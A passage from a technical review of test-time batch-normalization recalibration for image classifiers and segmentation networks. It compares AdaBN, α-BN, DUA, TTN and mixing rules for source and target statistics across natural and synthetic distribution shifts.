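ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. In Schneider and colleagues' test, recomputing the statistics left the error rate above 99%. Nado and colleagues used a DenseNet-121, because a ResNet-50 scores zero on this set by design. Accuracy rose from 1.80% to 1.87%, a gain of about five images out of 7,500. Calibration error fell from 40.7 to 29.0 points, but the network was still wrong 98% of the time and its confidence averaged about 31%.

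Nado and colleagues suggest that the training statistics may not represent such an adversarial selection, and Schneider and colleagues suspect a more severe covariate shift than in ImageNet-C. A simpler explanation is that the dataset's makers chose each photograph because a model misclassified it, and these mistakes have many causes. One photograph may show an object at an odd angle and another may show an object against a misleading background, and no single scaling and shift could correct both.

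ObjectNet deliberately varies such factors. Its 50,000 photographs show everyday objects in unusual positions, from unusual viewpoints and against varied backgrounds, and 109 of its 313 classes clearly match ImageNet classes. Recalibration lowered a ResNet-50's error from 78.2% to 76.0%, but it helped only with batches of more than about 64 to 128 images.

Schneider and colleagues argue that recalibration corrects only systematic shifts, those that many inputs share, and that ObjectNet has no such shift. They compared it with their shuffled version of ImageNet-C, in which each batch mixes corruption types and severities. They also tested two ResNet-50s without BN. One uses GroupNorm, which normalizes each image separately over groups of channels, and the other uses Fixup, which replaces normalization with a careful choice of starting weights. The table gives error rates:

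| Network | ObjectNet | Shuffled ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN, source statistics | 78.2% | 61.1% | 63.8% |
| BN, target statistics | 76.0% | 60.9% | 59.9% |
| GroupNorm | 70.8% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| Fixup | 71.5% | 56.8% | 65.0% |

On ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C with its corruptions shuffled together, both networks without BN did clearly better than the recalibrated one. The recalibrated network did best on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic images, and on ImageNet-C with its corruptions kept separate. ObjectNet therefore behaves like a set with a different shift in every image. Schneider and colleagues add that the features themselves are probably the main problem on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, in which case no change to the statistics would be enough.

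### Paintings, cartoons and sketches

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons and sketches. Recalibration lowered the ResNet-50's error by 3.9 points, as long as the batches held more than 32 images. It also lowered the error of the robustly trained networks that Schneider and colleagues tested, by 1.8 to 5.3 points. The network trained with DeepAugment improved most, from 57.8% error to 52.5%.

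The gain on ImageNet-R is about a third of the ResNet-50's 11.5-point gain on ImageNet-C. Cartoons and oil paintings differ from photographs in different ways, but renditions may still share some features, such as flatter colors and less fine texture. Stylized ImageNet also covers many styles, but an algorithm made its images, unlike those in ImageNet-R. In Burns and Steinhardt's test, AdaBN raised accuracy on Stylized ImageNet from 7.1% to 10.2%, a gain close to the one on ImageNet-R.

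Other benchmarks separate the styles, so all target images in a test share one broad style. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) applied prediction-time BN with batches of 64 to two of them. Office-Home has 65 classes of everyday objects in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. DomainNet126 has 126 classes in clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. Each benchmark allows twelve transfers from one domain to another.

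Recomputing the statistics lowered average accuracy from 59.8% to 59.3% on Office-Home and raised it from 56.7% to 59.0% on DomainNet126. By comparison, it raised accuracy from 18.2% to 31.7% on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The effect on natural shifts varied widely between domains. On DomainNet126, it ranged from a gain of 8.7 points on paintings to a loss of 2.5 points on clip art. On Office-Home, accuracy rose on five transfers and fell on seven, and all three networks trained on art did worse.

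Yu and colleagues suggest that natural shifts barely change the means and variances in BN layers. This doesn't fit their own results well, because replacing these statistics could not have raised accuracy by 8.7 points if they had hardly changed. The statistics probably do change in many of these transfers, but partly for reasons that recalibration should not correct, such as different backgrounds or a different mix of objects.

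Office-Home and DomainNet126 both involve style changes, but recalibration lost an average of half a point on one and gained 2.3 points on the other. A user therefore can't predict whether recalibration will help just from knowing that the style has changed.

### Shops, webcams and search engines

Li and colleagues first tested AdaBN on Office-31, a collection of 4,652 images of office objects in 31 classes. The images come from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. Average accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.7%, but only three of the six transfers gained:

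| Trained on | Tested on | Source statistics | AdaBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | webcam | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Amazon | SLR | 70.5% | 73.1% |
| SLR | webcam | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| webcam | SLR | 100% | 99.8% |
| SLR | Amazon | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| webcam | Amazon | 57.9% | 57.4% |

The losses are small enough to be chance. Still, recalibration gained 3.9 points from Amazon to the webcam and lost 0.5 points in the other direction. Whether it helps therefore depends on which collection the network learned from, as well as on how different the two collections look.

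Adaptation between Caltech-256 and Bing image search results showed the same asymmetry. AdaBN raised average accuracy from 49.9% to 51.7%, and almost all of the gain came from networks trained on Bing images and tested on Caltech-256. Li and colleagues suspect that Bing's search results are too varied and noisy to adapt to. That explanation fits Schneider and colleagues' argument, because a varied target set has no single shift to correct.

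Recalibration lowered accuracy in all five transfers to product pictures in Office-31 and Office-Home. Three of these losses were half a point or less, but a network trained on Office-Home's art lost 5.2 points on the same dataset's product pictures. Shops usually photograph products against a blank background, which fills much of the image with nearly constant values. This could change the statistics for the whole channel, as the black border did in the previous section. Neither team tested this explanation, and it does not account for why recalibration helped in four of the five transfers from product pictures, where the mismatch is reversed.

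### Images from other satellites

Li and colleagues saw their largest gains on a practical task, finding clouds in satellite images. They trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on 635 images from the GF2 satellite. They tested it on 324 images from GF1 and 113 from Tianhui, each more than 6,000 pixels wide and high. The satellites have different sensors and resolutions, so their images differ in texture, color and range of pixel values.

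AdaBN raised mean intersection over union (mIoU) from 38.95% to 64.50% on GF1 and from 14.54% to 29.66% on Tianhui. This metric divides the area that both the prediction and the ground truth assign to a class by the area that either assigns to it, then averages the ratios over all classes.

The second result is less impressive than it looks. If the score averages over two classes, cloud and clear, labeling every pixel as the more common class would score at least 25%. The network did worse than that on Tianhui before recalibration and perhaps no better afterward. The GF1 result is much stronger, but Li and colleagues report no score for new GF2 images, so we can't tell how much of the loss AdaBN recovered. They also collected the dataset themselves and did not compare AdaBN with any other adaptation method on it.

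Even so, the GF1 result is strong evidence that recalibration can help with more than artificial corruptions, because the images differ due to a new sensor, not algorithmic alteration. A new sensor changes colors and pixel values in every image it takes, much as a synthetic change of brightness or contrast does, but it doesn't change what counts as a cloud.

Driving scenes in bad weather would be another good test, but one recent result is weak evidence about BN networks. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* reports scores for SegFormer, a transformer that relies mainly on another kind of normalization, LayerNorm. The network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and tested on real scenes with fog, night, rain and snow. Recalibration lowered its mean IoU from 56.7% to 55.3%, with the largest drop at night, from 40.3% to 38.2%. The survey attributes the poor result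 to the network's reliance on LayerNorm. Recalibration could have changed only the network's few BN layers.

### Is "natural or synthetic" the right distinction?

The evidence fits better if we also ask whether the shift affects all images alike. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points, except for the satellites, where the score is mIoU:

| | Similar low-level change in every image | Low-level change that varies between images | Change in content or in part of the image |
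|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | GF1 satellite: +25.6; Tianhui satellite: +15.1 | ImageNet-R: +3.9 | ObjectNet: +2.2; ImageNet-V2: −3.7 to +0.6 |
| Synthetic | ImageNet-C: +11.5 | Stylized ImageNet: +3.1; shuffled ImageNet-C: +0.2 | CIFAR-10 with a black border: −12.5; TinyImageNet with a black border: −10.8 |

Recalibration clearly helped with both natural and synthetic shifts in the first column, and helped much less with both kinds in the second. In the third, it helped little or did harm. Recalibration does not always help with synthetic shifts. An algorithm adds the black border to every image, just as an algorithm adds the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but the border leaves the colors and textures in the middle of the image unchanged. With the border, recalibration lowered accuracy by more than 10 points on both datasets.

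This grouping was partly made in hindsight. Satellite images are in the first column on the assumption that a satellite's sensor affects all its images alike, which Li and colleagues didn't measure. DomainNet126 and Office-Home are hard to place because clip art differs from photographs in both style and composition. A stricter test would measure how much the shift varies between images before looking at accuracy, then check whether that measurement predicts the gain.

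Such a test would also require more varied benchmarks. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* warns against treating scores on a fixed set of 15 corruptions as a measure of general adaptability, because real shifts can combine changes in sensors, scenes and class frequencies. *MoETTA* (2025) also finds ImageNet-C too narrow and proposes a benchmark that mixes it with ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a set of sketches. It adds that a realistic stream may also contain some source images. Such a mixture is hard for plain recalibration because the images in a batch no longer share a shift.

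### What works when recalibration doesn't?

Two other methods in Yu and colleagues' comparison did much better on natural shifts. T3A keeps the source statistics and all the features, and adjusts only the final classifier, by updating a typical feature vector for each class as test images arrive. NRC retrains the whole network on the target set over several passes, and encourages images with similar features to receive the same label. Average accuracies were:

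| Benchmark | Source statistics | Prediction-time BN | T3A | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 18.2% | 31.7% | 18.1% | 32.1% |
| Office-Home | 59.8% | 59.3% | 63.8% | 69.6% |
| DomainNet126 | 56.7% | 59.0% | 61.3% | 65.8% |

T3A's results are almost the reverse of recalibration's. It gained nothing on ImageNet-C, where the corruption distorts the features that reach the classifier, but 4 points on Office-Home, where the features seem usable as they are and the classes are in slightly different places. Part of T3A's advantage may come from the networks. Those for Office-Home and DomainNet126 had an extra layer before the classifier, which Yu and colleagues think produced more informative features.

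NRC gained about 10 points on Office-Home and 9 on DomainNet126, so unlabeled target images contain useful information beyond means and variances. But it needs the whole target set in advance and far more computation than recomputing statistics. *Active Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found that, on shifts between domains, methods that train during prediction could not consistently outperform a network that simply used each test batch's statistics. The paper's own method, SimATTA, beat all of these methods by a substantial margin, with a person providing fewer than 300 labels for target images.

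## How much weight should the source statistics keep?

A recalibrated network can normalize with a weighted average of source and target statistics, which helps most when the target batch holds only a few images. The best average can still give the source more weight when batches are larger. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 did best with a target weight of about one-third when batches held 16 to 64 images.

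### Source statistics as imaginary examples

Schneider and colleagues mix the statistics with this rule:

mean = N/(N + n) · μ_s + n/(N + n) · μ_t

variance = N/(N + n) · σ_s² + n/(N + n) · σ_t²

The number of target images in the batch is n, and N is the prior strength, meaning that the source statistics count as much as N target images. The target statistics therefore get a weight of w = n/(N + n). With N = 16, this weight is 0.06 for a single image, 0.5 for a batch of 16 and 0.98 for a batch of 1,000. Setting N to 0 discards the source statistics, while a very large N results in effectively no adaptation.

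The rule lets a network adapt to one image at a time. With N = 1, which gives a single image half the weight, the ResNet-50 had an mCE of 117.8. Raising N to 16 lowered this to 71.4, better than the unadapted network's 76.7.

### The best weight for the mean

A short calculation shows where the best N lies if we consider only the mean of one channel. Suppose the source mean is a distance d from the true target mean, and the target activations have variance s². An average of n independent target activations then has an expected squared error of s²/n. The mixed mean takes a share 1 − w of the gap d and a share w of the sampling error. The sampling error is zero on average, so the two contributions simply add up once squared:

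expected squared error = (1 − w)²d² + w²s²/n

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives:

−2(1 − w)d² + 2ws²/n = 0, so w = n/(n + s²/d²)

This is Schneider and colleagues' rule with N = s²/d². The best N depends on the shift d and the spread s of the activations but not on the batch size n. At this N, the expected squared error is s²/(N + n), the same as for an average of N + n real target examples.

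For example, let d = 0.5, s = 1 and n = 8. The best N is 1/0.25 = 4, and the table shows what happens with other values:

| N | Target weight w | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full replacement) | 1 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.102 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.083 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.094 |
| 16 | 0.33 | 0.125 |
| no adaptation | 0 | 0.250 |

The best mixture of source and target statistics removes a third of the error that full replacement leaves. With 100 target examples, it would remove only 4%, because the estimate of the target mean is already precise.

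N should be smaller when the shift is larger. In the one-channel example from the first section, the mean moved by 2 and the target standard deviation was 0.5, so the source mean is worth a sixteenth of an example. If the mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, the source mean is worth 100 examples.

N is in units of independent activations in the calculation, but Schneider and colleagues use images, whose neighboring activations are correlated. If one image carries as much information as 10 independent activations, an N of 4 activations equals 0.4 images. The gap d also differs between channels, so no single N is best for the whole network. The next section explains methods that try to address this by setting a weight for each layer or channel.

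More seriously, the formula ignores the effect on accuracy. It finds the best estimate of the target mean, even when subtracting that mean increases the classifier's error. In Burns and Steinhardt's example of label shift, the overall mean moves by 1.5 and the target variance is 2.75. The formula sets N to 1.2, so the statistics of any large batch almost fully replace the source statistics. Full replacement raises the classifier's error from 2.3% to about 27%, whereas a target weight of one-third would raise it to only 5.9%, and a weight of 0.1 to 3.0%.

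### Bounds that include the variance

Schneider and colleagues extended this kind of analysis to the variance. They used the squared Wasserstein distance again, now between the mixed statistics and the true target statistics and without dividing by the source variance. Treating the activations as independent draws from a normal distribution, they showed that the expected distance lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U:

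L = (σ_t − √[(Nσ_s² + (n − 1)σ_t²)/(N + n)])² + N²(μ_t − μ_s)²/(N + n)² + nσ_t²/(N + n)²

U = L + σ_t⁵ · (n − 1)/(2(N + n)²) · [(Nσ_s² + χ²σ_t²)/(N + n)]^(−3/2)

The last two terms of L are the error of the mean from the previous calculation, with w written as n/(N + n). The first term measures the error in the standard deviation, and it contains n − 1 because dividing by n makes the sample variance slightly too small on average. The extra term in U allows for random variation in the sample variance, and χ² is a low quantile of the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

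In the example with d = 0.5, n = 8 and N = 4, if both standard deviations are 1, L is 0.085 and U is 0.160 at a 95% confidence level. The error of the mean contributes 0.083 to each. When the variance also matters, the best N usually depends on n.

To relate this distance to accuracy, Schneider and colleagues assumed that classification error rises linearly with it. They also ignored the network's structure, and they describe the model's agreement with their experiments as qualitative. Based on both the model and the experiments, they advise setting N between 8 and 128 when a batch has fewer than 32 images, and suggest trying N = 0 first when it has 100 or more.

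### The best weight on ImageNet-C

Schneider and colleagues also measured the ResNet-50's mCE for many combinations of n and N, with both in powers of two. The table lists the best N for each batch size:

| Images per batch | Best N | Target weight w | mCE at best N | mCE at N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.06 | 71.4 | 117.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.11 | 69.6 | 98.1 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 67.5 | 81.1 |
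| 8 | 32 | 0.20 | 65.0 | 71.6 |
| 16 | 32 | 0.33 | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| 32 | 64 | 0.33 | 62.2 | 64.5 |
| 64 | 128 | 0.33 | 61.7 | 63.3 |

The calculation for the mean predicts a constant N and a weight that approaches 1 as batches grow, but in the experiment the best N rose from 16 to 128 and the weight leveled off at about one-third. The true best weight could differ somewhat because the neighboring grid values were 0.2 and 0.5.

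With 64 images and w = 0.33, the mCE was also lower than the 62.2 that the same network reached with statistics from all 50,000 images and no source weight. The difference is small, but estimation error can't explain it, because statistics from 50,000 images have almost none. The network therefore seems to do slightly better with a mix of source and target statistics than with accurate target statistics alone. This may be because training tuned the network's weights to the source statistics, or because the target statistics reflect changes that recalibration shouldn't remove.

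For very small batches, setting N too low hurts more than setting it too high. With a single image, N = 4 gave an mCE of 81.1, worse than no adaptation, while N = 128 gave 75.4. With 8 images, the mCE stayed between 65.0 and 69.4 for every N from 8 to 128.

With 8 images per batch, N = 32 worked best for the ordinary ResNet-50 and for six versions trained for robustness, including AugMix and DeepAugment.

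### A fixed weight for every batch

A simpler method uses the same w for every batch size. *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* (You, Li and Zhao, 2021) calls this α-BN, where α is the share of the source statistics. The paper sets α to 0.9 for classification (w = 0.1) and 0.7 for segmentation (w = 0.3).

They tested it on networks that had trained on several domains and then had to classify images from a domain left out of training. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Average accuracies were:

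| Benchmark | Source statistics | w = 0.1 | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.2% | 77.8% | 57.9% |
| PACS | 85.3% | 87.9% | 83.7% |
| Office-Home | 66.5% | 68.4% | 63.9% |

Full replacement lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, while a small target weight raised it. On DomainNet, a larger benchmark with 345 classes, the small weight raised accuracy only from 40.9% to 41.0%. Small batches don't fully explain the losses from full replacement, because You and colleagues found that full replacement also did worse on large shifts such as Office-Home, even with batches as large as 200 images.

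They argue that full replacement reduces the difference between domains but disturbs the separation between classes, because the learned weights no longer match the statistics. To test the first half of this claim, they trained a new classifier on labeled target features. It made fewer errors with target statistics than with source statistics, so full replacement had not destroyed the class information; the original classifier just made worse use of it.

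The evidence for the other half is weaker. You et al. plotted the features with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and saw wider class clusters after full replacement. But t-SNE does not preserve cluster sizes, so the plot can't establish that the classes really spread out. Differences in class frequencies could also have contributed to the large loss on VLCS.

The gains were larger for street scenes. A segmentation network trained on images from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and tested on photographs from Cityscapes improved from 28.4% to 43.9% mIoU with a target weight of 0.3. The average mIoU over seven such transfers rose from 28.7% to 38.0%. The extra computation took about 16 milliseconds per image.

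These averages include losses on some classes. When the training data also included SYNTHIA, a second synthetic dataset, α-BN raised the score for roads on the BDD-100K driving dataset from 40.7% to 74.9%, but lowered the score for people from 51.8% to 39.9%. On Mapillary, another set of street photographs, the score for people fell from 59.7% to 48.3%.

### Weights that grow along the stream

When images arrive one at a time, the target weight can start low and rise as more images come in. *The Norm Must Go On* does this with a running average that starts from the source statistics. Its method, Dynamic Unsupervised Adaptation (DUA), gives the k-th image a weight of:

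α_k = 0.1 × 0.94^k + 0.005

The first image gets a weight of 9.9% and the fiftieth gets 0.95%. Each new image gets less weight than the last, but the total target weight still grows because every update reduces the weight of the source statistics. After k images, the source statistics keep a weight of (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − α_k), where α_k is the weight given to the kth image when it arrives. The total target weight is therefore 55% after 10 images, 75% after 25 and 87% after 80.

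The constant 0.005 prevents adaptation from stopping early. Without it, the source statistics would keep about 20% of the weight however long the stream became, or about 40% with a decay factor of 0.90 instead of 0.94. This fits the paper's ablation on CIFAR-10-C, in which lower decay factors slowed adaptation and higher ones made it unstable.

DUA did much better than full replacement on CIFAR-10-C and slightly worse on ImageNet-C. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-26 had an error of 49.2% with source statistics, 32.9% with full replacement using the whole test set, and 26.8% with DUA after 80 images. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-18 had an error of 86.2% with source statistics, 77.3% with full replacement, and 78.2% with DUA after 100 images.

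The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source weight, because DUA also computes its statistics on 64 randomly cropped, flipped and rotated copies of each image. In Burns and Steinhardt's tests, augmentation helped AdaBN on CIFAR-10-C but not on ImageNet-C. This could explain why DUA beat full replacement on only one of these benchmarks.

The paper also concludes that the order of the images doesn't matter. Across 300 random orders of CIFAR-10-C, the average error after 25 images was 28.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points. But a random order mixes the classes, so this result doesn't cover streams in which one class arrives after another.

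Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures*, use a different kind of schedule. Their networks trace blood vessels in images of the retina and roads in aerial images. Instead of keeping a running average, they mix the source statistics with those of the current image alone and give the n-th image a target weight of:

w = √n/(√n + τ)

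With τ = 1, the setting used for retinal images, the weight is 0.50 for the first image, 0.83 for the 25th and 0.91 for the 100th. With τ = 5, the setting used for roads, the corresponding weights are 0.17, 0.50 and 0.67. The weight reaches one-half at image number τ².

Jang and colleagues justify the rising weight on target statistics by the training of γ and β, which their full method adjusts by one step per image. These parameters suit source statistics at first and gradually adapt to the target. Over n noisy steps, systematic progress grows in proportion to n and random variation in proportion to √n, so their ratio grows as √n. Greater precision in the target statistics cannot justify the rising weight, since each estimate still comes from one image.

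To compare normalization rules, they turned off this training and measured the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of their sizes:

| Normalization | Retina, same imaging method | Retina, different imaging method | Roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 53.5 | 37.7 | 61.4 |
| Current image only | 63.0 | 41.0 | 50.2 |
| Rule with prior strength N | 57.0 | 44.7 | 63.6 |
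| α-BN | 61.4 | 43.2 | 61.3 |
| Square-root schedule | 64.1 | 47.1 | 62.8 |

The schedule gave the best Dice scores on both groups of retinal images, and the rule with prior strength N was best on roads. On a related score for unbroken lines, the schedule was best in all three groups, but by only 0.1 points on roads.

γ and β stayed fixed in this comparison, so these results don't support the explanation based on them. The schedule may have done well simply because its average weight suited the images. Over a stream of 20 images with τ = 1, w averages 0.74, compared with the 0.3 that You and colleagues recommend for segmentation. A fixed weight near 0.74 would be a useful control.

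Another ablation better supports a rising weight. Jang and colleagues tracked the improvement over the source model as the stream progressed. A mixture with mostly source statistics led at first, while target statistics alone started worst and later overtook it. The square-root schedule outperformed both throughout, and also outperformed linear and logarithmic schedules.

### Averaging variances or pooling the data

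Mixing two variances is less straightforward than mixing two means. If a share w of the data comes from the target and the rest from the source, the variance of the mixed data is:

(1 − w)σ_s² + wσ_t² + w(1 − w)d²

The last term comes from the distance d between the means. The source mean lies wd from the mixed mean, and the target mean lies (1 − w)d from it. Weighting the squared distances by the two shares gives (1 − w)w²d² + w(1 − w)²d² = w(1 − w)d². Li and colleagues' rule for combining target batches in AdaBN includes the same kind of term.

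DUA, Schneider and colleagues, and Jang and colleagues all average the variances and omit this term. In the paper by You and colleagues, the α-BN formula averages the standard deviations instead, which gives an even smaller result unless the two standard deviations are equal.

In the one-channel example, the source has mean 0 and variance 1, and the target has mean 2 and variance 0.25. With w = 0.5, the mixed mean is 1, and the three rules give:

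| Rule | Variance used | Output for a corrupted activation 0.5x + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the standard deviations | 0.56 | 0.67x + 1.33 |
| Average the variances | 0.625 | 0.63x + 1.26 |
| Variance of the mixed data | 1.625 | 0.39x + 0.78 |

The offset is twice the spread in every row, so the rules differ only in the overall scale of the normalized channel.

The appropriate rule depends on what the mixture is for. Averaging the variances makes sense for estimating the target variance, because the distance between the source and target means isn't part of the target's own spread. But adding N images with the source statistics to the batch would produce the larger variance. So in Schneider and colleagues' rule, describing N as a number of imaginary images is exact for the mean but not for the variance.

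### Choosing the weight without target labels

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* describes the need to select N as a limitation of Schneider and colleagues' rule. Schneider and colleagues selected N on ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions and then applied it to the 15 test corruptions. A user can do the same by corrupting labeled source images, which requires no target labels but does require a good guess about the kind of shift to expect.

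The other methods have a similar problem. You et al. used scores on labeled target data to judge how sensitive α-BN is to its weight. Jang et al. chose a larger τ for road images because they vary more, but gave no formula for computing τ from unlabeled images. DUA's decay factor of 0.94 came from results on CIFAR-10-C, although the paper then used the same value for its other tasks.

Another option is to estimate N = s²/d² from the target batch. The squared difference between the batch mean and the source mean overestimates d² by s²/n on average, so s²/n has to be subtracted first. In the example with d = 0.5 and 8 activations, the uncorrected estimate of d² averages 0.375 instead of 0.25, which would give an N of about 2.7 instead of 4. With a small batch, the corrected estimate is noisy and can even be negative, in which case there is no clear evidence of a shift and w should be 0.

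Some methods set the weight according to the measured shift. The survey describes ERSK, which sets the momentum of a running average from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the batch statistics and the source statistics. Computing the divergence requires no labels, but the result doesn't show whether the shift comes from a corruption or a change in class frequencies. If a larger divergence leads to a larger target weight, a batch containing a single class could receive a large weight just when recalibration does the most harm. A network can also learn the weight during training, but then the weight depends on data available before deployment.

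Without any of this information, a low target weight is the safer choice for classification. With 8 images from ImageNet-C, a target weight of 0.06 produced half of the gain from full adaptation on 50,000 images, while a weight of 0.89 produced about a third. The earlier check on labeled source images also works for a mixture if the batches have the intended size. If accuracy falls, w may be too high for that batch size.

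## Which layers should be recalibrated?

In convolutional networks, the safest choice is usually to recalibrate the early BN layers and keep the source statistics in some of the last ones. This retains much of the gain on corrupted images and prevents most of the loss when a batch has an unusual mix of classes. A single target weight for the whole network can't treat early and late layers differently. The best number of layers to leave unchanged varies between networks, and in one test on transformers, recalibrating the later layers worked better.

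### Two reasons for a channel's mean to move

Both the corruption in a target batch and its mix of classes can shift a channel's mean. If the corruption shifts the mean by Δ and the class mix by δ, recalibration removes both shifts, although it should remove only Δ. The activations are therefore off by Δ with source statistics and by −δ with target statistics, so recalibration improves the channel's mean only if |δ| is smaller than |Δ|.

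For example, suppose an early channel detects edges. A corruption moves its mean by 2, and a batch of only cat pictures moves it by 0.1. Recalibration then reduces the error in the mean from 2 to 0.1. In a deep channel that responds to cats, the corruption might move the mean by 0.5 and the cat pictures by 3, so recalibration increases the error from 0.5 to 3.

Burns and Steinhardt give the usual account, that shallow layers represent edges and colors, which are mostly unrelated to class, while deeper layers represent more abstract, class-specific features. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *TTN*, add that differences between domains fade with depth. In other words, δ grows with depth and Δ shrinks. The evidence that δ grows is much stronger than the evidence that Δ shrinks.

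### Recalibrating only the last layer

Nado and colleagues kept the source statistics in every BN layer of a ResNet-20 except the last, which took its statistics from each test batch. On CIFAR-10-C, this was noticeably worse than no recalibration. They conclude that the last layer can't compensate for the mismatch built up in earlier layers. An unusual class mix probably isn't the cause, because their setting assumes randomly drawn batches. By the last layer, the corruption has also passed through many ReLUs, so it may no longer resemble the single scaling and shift that recalibration can undo.

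They then removed all the BN layers and added one immediately before the final linear layer. Recalibrating this single layer kept most of the usual improvement in calibration.

The two results seem to conflict, since only one late layer adapts in each network, but the position of that layer may explain the difference. In a standard ResNet-20, the last BN layer is on a branch whose output the network adds to a shortcut from an earlier point. Recalibrating the layer corrects the branch but leaves the shortcut unchanged, so the two may no longer be compatible. In the rebuilt network, the single BN layer normalizes everything that reaches the classifier. However, the rebuilt network also learned different weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

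### Corruptions also shift late layers

Schneider and colleagues measured how far ImageNet-C moved the statistics of each layer in a ResNet-50. The shift, averaged over the corruptions, was largest in the early and late downsampling layers, which resize the feature maps between stages of the network.

Every corrupted version in ImageNet-C contains the same images, so changes in class frequency can't explain the shift in the late layers. In Li and colleagues' pilot experiment, the statistics of a deep layer could also be used to identify which collection a batch came from. Both results are evidence against the idea that Δ steadily disappears with depth. But they don't show that late layers need recalibration, because a large shift in one layer may affect accuracy less than a small shift in another.

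### Leaving the deep layers alone

Burns and Steinhardt also studied the effect of depth with their label-shift test, in which AdaBN did worse as they removed classes from CIFAR-10-C. When the last 16 of their WideResNet's 37 BN layers kept their source statistics, accuracy stayed high even with only one class left.

Leaving the first 1, 4 or 16 layers alone didn't help, so the benefit of leaving the last 16 alone comes from their position and not simply from recalibrating fewer layers. The pattern was the same on TinyImageNet-C, but the difference between early and late layers was smaller.

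Vianna and colleagues varied the cutoff more finely in a ResNet-26, recalibrating every BN layer up to a chosen point. On clean images from only a few classes, accuracy fell slowly as they recalibrated the early layers and faster as they added later ones. On corrupted images from all ten classes, stopping somewhere between layers 8 and 15 was much more accurate than using the source statistics. With fewer classes, stopping in that range was much more accurate than recalibrating every layer, and often more accurate than using the source statistics.

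They also identified the 10% of channels in each layer whose statistics moved furthest. The channels identified with single-class batches overlapped more with those identified with all-class batches in early layers than in late ones, as expected if δ grows with depth. But batches of airplanes and batches of cats shifted the statistics of substantially different channels throughout the network. Depth is therefore only a rough guide to which channels are sensitive to a particular class.

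These experiments support keeping the training statistics in deep layers because those layers are sensitive to class, even though corruptions shift them too. There is less reason to keep the training statistics if each class is as common in the target data as it was in training.

In the PyTorch code given earlier, applying the loop to only the first k BN layers leaves the deep layers unchanged. Those layers stay in evaluation mode and keep their stored statistics. PyTorch lists layers in the order the code defines them, which may differ from the order data passes through them, so the list is worth checking before choosing k.

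### How TTN learns a weight for each channel

Lim and colleagues' method, TTN, gives every channel its own target weight. It learns these weights after the network's ordinary training but before deployment, using labeled source data. (Vianna and colleagues use the name "TTN" for ordinary prediction-time BN.)

The method starts by scoring each channel's sensitivity to a change of domain. Lim and colleagues take 1,024 training images and make an altered copy of each by jittering or inverting its colors or turning it gray. For each image, they compute the gradient g of the classification loss with respect to the channel's γ, and the gradient g′ for the altered copy. They do the same for β. The similarity s is the average over all N images of the cosine between the two gradients:

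s = (1/N) Σ g·g′ / (|g| |g′|)

A channel has only one γ, so for a single channel each term is +1 if the image and its copy would push γ in the same direction, and −1 if they would push it in opposite directions. If the directions agree for 80% of the images, s is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. After rescaling the similarities across the network to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

D = 1 − (s_γ + s_β)/2

The starting weight is w₀ = D². Squaring exaggerates the differences between channels, so scores of 0.9 and 0.3 become weights of 0.81 and 0.09.

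Next, each BN layer switches to a mixture of source and batch statistics. The mean is the usual weighted average. The variance is that of the mixed data, so it includes a term for the distance between the two means. Several other methods omit this term.

Training then adjusts w on augmented source images while everything else in the network stays fixed. It minimizes:

classification loss + λ Σ (w − w₀)²

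The second term keeps the weights close to their starting values, and Lim and colleagues set λ to 1. At test time, w is fixed. Each layer computes the batch statistics, mixes them with the source statistics and normalizes the batch.

For a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the learned weights averaged 0.40 and decreased from the shallow layers to the deep ones. Lim and colleagues take this as a sign that deeper layers carry less domain information. Alternatively, the early layers may already have removed most of the shift, so noisy batch statistics would help little in the deeper ones.

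### TTN's results by batch size

The table gives error rates at the highest corruption severity. With source statistics, the error was 18.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 93.3% on ImageNet-C. "Rule with N" is Schneider and colleagues' mixture, with N chosen for each batch size.

| Images per batch | CIFAR-10-C, full replacement | CIFAR-10-C, w = 0.2 everywhere | CIFAR-10-C, TTN | ImageNet-C, full replacement | ImageNet-C, rule with N | ImageNet-C, TTN |
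|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% | | | |
| 64 | 15.0% | 12.7% | 11.8% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 72.2% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 12.9% | 12.1% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 85.7% | 86.7% | 77.0% |
| 2 | 35.7% | 15.5% | 15.8% | 95.4% | 90.2% | 81.5% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 15.6% | 18.0% | 99.9% | 91.1% | 88.5% |

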